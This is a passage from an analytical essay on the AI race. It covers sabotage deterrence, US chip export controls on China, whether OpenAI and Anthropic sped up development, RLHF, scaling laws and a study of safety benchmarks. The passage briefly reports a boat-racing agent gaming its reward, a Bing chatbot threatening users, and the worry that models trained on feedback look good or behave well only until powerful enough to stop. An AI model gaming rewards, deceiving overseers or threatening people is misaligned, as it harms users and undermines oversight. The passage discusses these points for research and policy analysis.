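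Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes. In that ranking, the dangers and the doubts about the prize are not enough to make restraint the better choice. Restraint becomes better only in the last row, where two states that hold back can also cooperate, and each gains more from this than from winning alone. An official who thinks such cooperation is impossible could accept everything before that row and still want to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

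### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would not let a rival get far ahead in AI. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, where one country's attempt at a monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so they expect the state to disable the project preemptively. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that expects its project to be a target would have little reason to start one.

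*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks that escalate from hacking and tampering with models to destroying data centres. It cites the Allied sabotage of German nuclear research during the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The threat of such attacks can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it.

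Attacks can also strengthen a rival's resolve. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has found that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret and more determined effort to build nuclear weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that MAIM could last, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without giant data centres, which are the easiest targets. Companies may also use AI to strengthen their defences against hackers, which could leave missiles as the only effective threat. A mistaken report of a hidden project might then lead to nuclear war. MAIM also requires every important government to believe in the danger beforehand, because one that doesn't won't understand why others are threatening it. Other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argue that mutual sabotage probably won't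 work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should try MAIM, since even a temporary delay might give them time to agree on something better.

### What the American controls restrict

The United States has tried a milder way of holding back a rival. In October 2022 it barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, without a licence. The rules limited the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as well as its computing power, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. They also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them.

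Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with chip-to-chip connections just slow enough to be legal to export. The United States restricted those too in October 2023. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, a practice that remained largely legal until November 2026.

### Have the controls held China back?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Orders from other Chinese companies support his claim. According to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), they ordered about two million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The H200 was by then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips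 To China With Restrictions* (2026). The companies probably would not have ordered so many if they could have bought enough chips of the same quality in China.

They also put effort into getting around the controls. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The forecast was made before the United States restricted renting. It suggests that chips were scarce in China, but also that the controls left large gaps.

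### Have they spurred China on?

Chinese companies began by stockpiling chips. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter rules. The stockpiles probably delayed the effect of the controls.

Companies and the state also put more money into Chinese chips. In 2024, the government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Huawei has made significant progress with its Ascend 910C, though Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* still places the chip behind Nvidia's in performance. Chinese manufacturers planned to triple their output in 2026, according to BGR.

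China had wanted to make its own chips long before the controls, and it created its first national chip fund in 2014. The controls had a greater effect on demand for Chinese chips. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior chips from Huawei while they could get Nvidia's. When the United States cut off that supply, Huawei gained customers, income and engineers with a strong interest in making its chips work.

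DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company making better use of limited chips. It reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about $5.6 million of chip time, not counting earlier research. Its engineers had written special code to work around the H800's slow connections, so the restriction led directly to an invention. Amodei replied in January 2025 that training costs had been falling throughout the industry and that V3 was roughly in line with that trend. He still wanted stricter controls, because a company that learns to use chips efficiently can do even more with more of them.

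DeepSeek also published its methods, so its savings helped developers everywhere. Those savings may have made a future agreement harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman base their hopes for inspection on the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need, but they acknowledge that more efficient training could make such projects harder to detect.

### Selling the chips again

By the end of 2025, some American officials had also come to believe that the controls were helping Chinese chipmakers. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for chip independence without giving up the American lead. David Sacks argued that China would develop fewer chips of its own if it depended on American ones.

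Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions in the January 2026 rules. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

China's response to the offer suggests that restriction alone was not driving it towards its own chips. In January, Chinese officials told companies to buy the H200 only in special circumstances. They relented in March, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). But in May, after the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, the companies held back, following guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted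 H200* mentions an official wish to support domestic chips and a fear of hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October, but it then stopped shipments without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China.

Beijing's reluctance has two plausible explanations. China may have been determined to make its own chips whatever the United States did, in which case the controls did little to spur that effort. Or the controls may have convinced Chinese leaders that they could never again rely on American suppliers, and a partial reopening was not enough to change their minds. If the second is right, a government that provokes a rival by mistake cannot undo the damage just by reversing its policy.

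### The rule of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, the United States restricted remote access to its chips, giving new evidence to anyone in Beijing who had expected the opening to be temporary. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-owned company access to more computing power than roughly 750 H200s provide. They also need one to ship certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said the purpose was to close a way around existing restrictions.

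Investors reacted as though the rule would both slow China and spur it. The Business Times reports that shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6% the next day, while shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Share prices reflect guesses about profits, so they are only weak evidence about technology, but these guesses are consistent with the other evidence.

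China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi Jinping still met in Shenzhen that week. China's summary of the meeting left out chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports, but promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders had already agreed to the channel in September, while earlier controls were in force. So the controls have not ruled out talks on safety, though they may have made them harder. Fear of a reaction also affects enforcement. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against a company suspected of smuggling chips in order to avoid a "blow up" with China, according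 to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

### Why the gap between models cannot settle the question

People often judge the controls by how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that the lag had averaged about seven months since 2023. Without the controls, the lag might have been smaller, or it might have been larger if the controls pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

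The gap between Chinese and American models can also stay small despite a severe shortage of chips, because Chinese developers can learn from published research and train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. A country with a tenth as many chips as its rival might have a model nearly as good but be able to run only a tenth as many copies of it. If armies, businesses and laboratories come to rely on large numbers of AI agents, that difference could matter more than being a few months behind in model quality.

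The effects also arrive at different times. A developer feels a shortage as soon as its stockpile runs low, but a new chip industry takes years to build. Suppose the controls hold Chinese developers back until 2030 but lead China to make all the chips it needs by 2032 instead of 2037. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would think the controls worthwhile, while someone who expects it in 2035 would see a stronger rival that the United States could no longer restrain by withholding chips. Much of the disagreement over chip controls is therefore about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

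The evidence so far suggests that the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers and strengthened Chinese chipmakers. That doesn't show that they backfired, especially since there is no public sign that they led Beijing to start a crash programme for superintelligence. Whether they made anyone safer is also unproven, because that depends on how the United States uses the time gained. Sullivan's aim in 2022 was as large a lead as possible, which doesn't specify when the country would be far enough ahead to slow down. Neither the 2022 controls nor the 2026 rule requires American developers to use any of their lead to work on safety. Whether they do so is largely up to companies that are also competing with one another, including some whose founders set out to be more careful than the rest.

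## Did safety-minded companies speed up the race they joined?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all worried about powerful AI before they set out to build it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders also distrusted a company already building it, and hoped a more careful competitor would lead to a better outcome. Each founding added a competitor to the race, the route called entry.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

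Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Some of the company's early money came through the small circle of people already worried about superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn about it, introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later bought a stake. When Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names.

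Elon Musk had also invested in DeepMind, and he distrusted its new owner, Google. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he testified in 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that Google's co-founder Larry Page would not have minded if AI wiped out humanity, as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk wanted an open-source nonprofit, which he saw as the opposite of Google. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes him as saying that Google then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

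Musk gave that account a decade later, in a case he wanted to win, so emails from the time are better evidence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Another email, which OpenAI has published, contains his plan for bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

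OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it had produced anything. Musk thought announcing $100 million in funding would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

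OpenAI's founders also had a different idea of safety from the one that later became common. They hoped to spread AI so widely that many systems of similar ability would keep any bad one in check. When a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, so OpenAI's openness was partly a way of competing for researchers.

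### The $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money would fund. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations working only on reducing risk.

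The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it harder for the foundation to judge OpenAI as an outsider would, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant on the funder's side puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. The participant thinks that without it, OpenAI would most likely have looked for investors and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its other donors might have given more.

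Another commenter replied that the money could still have affected whether OpenAI succeeded, and compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. OpenAI has said that donors gave its nonprofit about $135 million. At those odds, $135 million would give a 74% chance of at least one breakthrough, and the $105 million left without the grant would give 65%. The funder's side objected that investors also pay for smaller successes, so a laboratory can raise money without a major breakthrough. If so, the grant made even less difference to OpenAI's progress.

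The board seat turned out to give little control. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner of CSET joined it. In November 2023, she and three other directors fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. Karnofsky has since said that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

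### Anthropic

Dario Amodei helped lead the teams that built OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he wanted OpenAI to build larger models as fast as possible but delay their release to allow time to make them safe. Altman instead turned GPT-3 into a commercial product within months. Some of Amodei's colleagues told directors that Altman consulted people about decisions he had already made. Amodei and his group left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021.

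They left in a hurry. One of them told Hao they were "on a clock", because the cost of training the best models was rising so fast that a new company would soon be unable to catch up. Hao thinks Amodei wanted more control over AI as well as more safety. In The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk says the founders left because they had lost trust in Altman. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive and it is better to build your own company and set an example.

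In March 2023, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also kept the first version of Claude private in 2022.

Musk re-entered the race in March 2023, when he registered his AI company xAI. That same month, he signed a public letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he had disclosed xAI when he signed. The judge called it ironic that a man who feared extinction from AI was building a company in the same field. She later dismissed his lawsuit because the jury found that he had brought it too late.

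### When does a careful newcomer reduce the danger?

A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for a careful company to make the race safer. The numbers are an illustration and don't estimate any real company's risk. Suppose the chance of disaster without the new company is r. If the company enters, it wins with probability p, and its own AI then causes a disaster with probability s. If it loses, the chance of disaster is r + d, where d is the extra risk from a faster race. The total risk with the newcomer is

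ps + (1 − p)(r + d)

Entry lowers the risk if p(r − s) is greater than (1 − p)d. With r at 20%, s at 10% and p at 25%, entry lowers the risk if d is below about 3.3 percentage points and raises it if d is above that. The total risk falls from 20% to 19% if d is 2 points, but rises to 21.25% if d is 5 points.

Competition can also make the newcomer less careful. If it adds as much risk to the newcomer's AI as to everyone else's, s becomes 10% + d, and the break-even value of d drops to 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the largest d at which entry still helps for other values of p and s, with r again at 20%.

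| Newcomer's chance of winning (p) | Its own risk (s) is 10% | Its own risk (s) is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 25% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 40% | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |

A company that competes harder might raise its chance of winning from 25% to 40%. But if this also raises its own risk, s, from 10% to 15%, the break-even value of d is still 3.3 points, and d has probably grown because rivals must now hurry to keep up. If s reaches 20%, the company is no safer than the developers it meant to replace, and any acceleration makes its entry harmful.

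Founders often reply that someone else would have entered the race if they hadn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an ordinary company would have taken their place and sped up the race just as much. The risk without the careful founders is then r + 0.5d, and the break-even point rises from 3.3 points to 10. So the case for entry depends heavily on how replaceable the founders were.

A founder should also count the companies that may follow from their own. OpenAI brought together the people who went on to found Anthropic, and Musk's quarrel with OpenAI preceded xAI. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview with The Economist, Musk says that creating OpenAI and having Anthropic spin out of it had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he had not intended. But he also owns a competitor, and his view that "all roads lead to acceleration", quoted by MyJoyOnline, is a convenient excuse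 for having joined the race himself.

### The "moderate accelerationist" charge

In September 2025, a critic within the AI safety movement argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. The critic meant that the founders had sped up AI while giving mistaken reasons why this would make it safer, not that they wanted faster progress for its own sake, as accelerationists usually do.

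1. At OpenAI, the founders pushed language models to a size that others thought extravagant. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which was ten times as many as any comparable model before it. Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale.
2. They published their results, including the scaling laws that suggested larger models would keep improving. Researchers at Google and Meta then pressed for more resources to build such models, and Chinese companies became more interested in them.
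3. They founded a competitor that needed ever more money. A 2023 pitch to investors planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months.
4. Anthropic began to offer things its rivals lacked. In 2023, Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as OpenAI's model. In October 2024, Anthropic released an early system that could operate a computer by itself.
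5. Its safety commitments were voluntary, and it resisted stricter rules. It asked California to remove enforcement before any harm had occurred from SB 1047, and gave the bill only cautious support after changes.

The critic admits that the case is one-sided and that others shared the responsibility. Sutskever and Alec Radford were central to the GPT models, for instance, and Altman decided when to sell them. The critic also thinks Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI in its releases, but considers this a poor standard.

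The first two steps are strong evidence that Amodei's group sped up the work, but it is less clear by how much. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and Hao concludes that nobody else was ready to spend as much on language models. But other companies were already building larger models. Google described one with 11 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, about eleven times the size of GPT-2, which came out a year earlier. At that pace, somebody else might have reached GPT-3's size a year or so later.

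Other companies were slower to sell their AI models. Google had a capable chatbot by 2020 but kept it private. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and within months they merged the company's two main AI laboratories to catch up. OpenAI may therefore have sped up the race more by showing that people would use a chatbot than by building the model.

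Anthropic had some influence on when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. This is specific, dated evidence for the entry argument. It suggests an effect of weeks or months, because OpenAI already had the underlying model and planned to release a stronger one soon.

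### Would it have happened anyway?

Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, replied that the founders could easily have raised the same money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thinks they chose investors who cared about safety because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape the company's early strategy. He acknowledged that having such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit at first. He also acknowledged that he had hesitated to invest because it would signal approval. His general policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on safety.

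This argument defends the investors well, but the founders less well. If Anthropic would have found other backers, Tallinn's investment added little to the race. But the founders' skills were much rarer than money, and investors could not easily have replaced them if they had stayed at OpenAI or refused to build large models. Still, they might have made OpenAI stronger by staying, so the race would not necessarily have been slower without Anthropic.

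Defenders of the company also argue that if everyone who fears AI refuses to develop it, the people left at the frontier will care less about the danger, while progress may slow only a little. The calculation above supports this argument if careful staff lower s, but less so if careful people in a competitive company gradually come to act like everyone else. One Anthropic employee answered the critic by describing written conditions for quitting, such as a severe breach of the company's scaling policy or the abolition of the trust that helps choose its board. Others pressed him on how serious a breach would have to be, since the company can change the policy.

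Another reply is that earlier progress may be safer. Chips keep improving even if nobody trains large models on them. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, researchers who wait six years to try a powerful new method can start with eight times as much for the same money, and AI may advance in one sudden jump. This unused computing power is called a hardware overhang. If researchers start early, AI improves in smaller steps, and people have time to study each generation and adapt. Altman wrote in 2023 that short timelines with a slow final transition seemed the safest combination.

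Christiano, now known for his work on AI alignment, has said this effect seems real in hindsight. He guessed that it mattered more than all the extra safety research people would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier. But demand also affects the supply of chips. After ChatGPT, Nvidia expanded production and Microsoft built more data centres, so early progress used up some of the overhang but also helped create more computing power. Altman himself sought huge investments in chip factories. The reply is strongest if chips would have improved almost as fast without the AI boom, and if developers spend the earlier years learning how to control AI.

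OpenAI's founding therefore probably sped up the race substantially. Anthropic's founding probably added to the pressure too, though its founders' earlier work at OpenAI may have had a larger effect. Whether either company raised the total risk also depends on what its safety efforts achieved, and Anthropic makes a specific claim about its own.

### Has there been a race to the top?

Amodei argues that a careful company can improve its rivals by making them compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He told Time that Anthropic was trying to pull the industry in "a direction where everyone can be the good guy". In the calculation, good examples would lower the risk from the other developers by some amount m, offsetting part of d. With the original numbers and a d of 5 points, m would have to be at least 1.7 points for Anthropic's entry to break even.

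The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It set thresholds for dangerous abilities and tied each to stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Several rivals then adopted related practices.

| Practice | At Anthropic | At rivals | Other reasons rivals had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds for dangerous abilities | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta and xAI (in draft) in February 2025 | Government requests from 2023, later law |
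| Extra safeguards on a model that might help make biological weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI in July 2025 | Fear of liability and of a public disaster |
| Published principles for how a model should behave | May 2023 | OpenAI in May 2024 | Customers want predictable products |

The thresholds are the best evidence for Amodei's claim. Anthropic published its version first, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's had a similar structure. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had helped develop the idea and urged all developers to adopt it. The British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised the South Korean and British governments in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks. Anthropic gave these governments a working example to point to, which may have mattered as much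 as any direct pressure on its rivals.

The order in which the two companies added safeguards against biological weapons is less informative, because OpenAI had already planned them in its own framework and its models reached the relevant level of ability at about the same time as Anthropic's. OpenAI would probably have added them without Anthropic, though they might have been less strict. Published principles for model behaviour also have a commercial use, because businesses that build on a model need to know what it will refuse to do.

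Other safety practices began elsewhere, so Anthropic cannot take credit for them merely because it follows them too. OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders then worked, delayed the release of the full GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse. The same year, Google researchers proposed "model cards", short reports on a model's uses and limits. OpenAI also had outsiders test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release in March 2023.

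New laws have made the comparison harder. The European Union's rules for the most powerful models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, followed in January 2026. Both require large developers to have a written framework for severe risks, so a company that still publishes one in 2026 may simply be obeying the law. But companies adopted voluntary frameworks first, and lawmakers wrote rules that resemble them, which supports the argument that a careful company can shape law. Anthropic's resistance to parts of SB 1047 suggests that the law it helped to shape was also milder than some alternatives.

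The frameworks lasted into 2026, but their strictest promises did not. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would define the safeguards for its fourth level of danger before building a model at the third. In May 2025, it treated Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model without having published that definition, explaining that a 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate.

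Companies can also copy each other's exceptions to safety rules. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. OpenAI may or may not have taken the idea from Anthropic, but the least careful developer could now give both companies a reason to relax their safeguards. Altman also cited Anthropic and xAI in May 2025 when he proposed turning OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose alongside profit. This form was stricter for Anthropic than an ordinary company's would have been, but at OpenAI it replaced a structure that had capped investors' returns.

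So Anthropic probably brought forward the publication of safety frameworks, by months or perhaps a year or two, and gave lawmakers something to build on. It is much harder to show that its example made rivals give up a profitable release or spend significantly longer on testing, the changes that would most reduce the risk from their models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chance of winning, p, has risen. In July 2026 Musk wrote that it was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). A higher p strengthens the case for Anthropic's entry only if its own risk, s, has stayed well below its rivals'.

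Outsiders could judge that better if rivals tested one another's models. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in 2025 with models already on sale and published the results. The News International reports that Musk wants to give leading developers a week or two to examine each competitor's model before release, because he thinks scrutiny from rivals would keep companies honest.

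## Does safety research speed up AI development?

A safety researcher can add to the race through the supply route, without founding a company or selling anything. Critics say this happened with research on scaling laws and training from human feedback, both of which Dario Amodei worked on at OpenAI.

### Training from human feedback

Programmers find it hard to write a rule that rewards exactly what they want. For example, an agent that earns points in a boat-racing game may learn to circle through the same bonus targets without finishing the race. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that replaces the written rule with human judgement.

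1. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer.
3. The agent practises against the reward model's scores, which cost almost nothing, while people go on judging new clips.

With about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

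In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he saw reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as groundwork. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to do what they rate highly. This may fail once the actions are too complicated to judge, or if the AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought even the basic version was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could study those problems.

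The method worked very well on language models. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever it sees, so it may answer a question with another question, as if completing a quiz. OpenAI had people write good answers for the model to imitate, then had them rank the model's own answers, and used a reward model based on those rankings to train it further. In early 2022, the company reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For a model of GPT-3's size, the extra training took about 2% of the computing power of the original training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used the same approach.

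### How much time did it cost?

Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period. A 0.3% speedup over four years is about four days. He thinks training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well as human feedback for commercial purposes, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to them. He also expects that safety researchers accidentally speed up AI progress only a little, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

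Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He said ChatGPT had started a contest between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and he attributed most of its success to training on human feedback. He added that Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had a similar training process. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He argued that they would have noticed soon anyway, perhaps when GPT-4 came out.

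Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement when they put numbers on their views. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. If human feedback accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, the lowest share Habryka had claimed, his estimate implies that human feedback brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. Habryka was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the laboratories then in the lead.

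The evidence is mixed on how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) itself mattered. OpenAI had sold a model that imitated highly rated answers, then a successor that added reinforcement learning, and Christiano saw a real but modest improvement. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted some of its users. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the cheaper methods could not produce a chatbot fit to sell. Another commenter blamed poor training data, since earlier models without RLHF had behaved better. DeepMind had also described a chatbot trained from human feedback in September 2022, which suggests that OpenAI was not far ahead of everyone else. It therefore seems more plausible that RLHF sped up AI development by weeks than by years, though nobody has measured the effect.

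In return, researchers got a working system whose failures they could study, and experience in putting theory into practice. Human feedback also provided components of more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. But Christiano concedes that he misjudged when those methods would start to work. He had expected interesting results from medium-sized models, but the methods needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback and spent the time on other work.

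One commenter argued that safety researchers' work on human feedback either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed it anyway, or sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can be valuable even if it is inevitable, and that any acceleration has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but it means that developing human feedback sooner produces both the benefit and the harm. Another objection is that human feedback hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, even if what they do instead only looks good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without human feedback, and that if developers didn't have it, they would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes.

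### Scaling laws

Christiano thinks there is a stronger case against safety-minded people for helping to train large language models than for developing human feedback. Scaling laws are central to that case. Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known version in January 2020. They measured a model's loss, which is low when the model predicts text well, and found that it falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power C:

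loss = (k/C)^0.05

Here k is a constant, and the formula applies when the developer chooses a suitable model size for each computing budget. Ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, whether the starting budget is small or large. If three small models, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the last, have losses of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18, a developer can predict a loss of about 2.83 for the next model in the series before paying to train it.

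The curve made a large training run less risky. Without it, a company that spent a hundred times more than anyone before might have found that progress had stopped. OpenAI later reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Investors still had to guess what a lower loss would be worth, because the curve doesn't show when a model will learn to write a working program or pass a law exam.

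In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj argues that nobody would have wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training without this knowledge, and that people who feared AI supplied it. He admits that it might all have happened anyway. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already published similar curves for language, images and speech in December 2017, with no evident safety motive, which supports that possibility. Their paper didn't start a rush to build giant models, so the discovery apparently also needed a laboratory willing to bet on it.

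Scaling laws are also useful for safety work, because they give people some warning of how fast AI will improve. But a laboratory could have used them to plan its safety research without publishing them. Publishing them extended that warning to outsiders, but also gave competitors a reason to invest.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Some safety research may be ordinary AI development under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by checking whether generally more capable models also score higher on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. If they do, a developer can report progress on safety just by building a bigger model.

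The researchers, many of them from the Center for AI Safety, gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single capability score that best summarised the differences between the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

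| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
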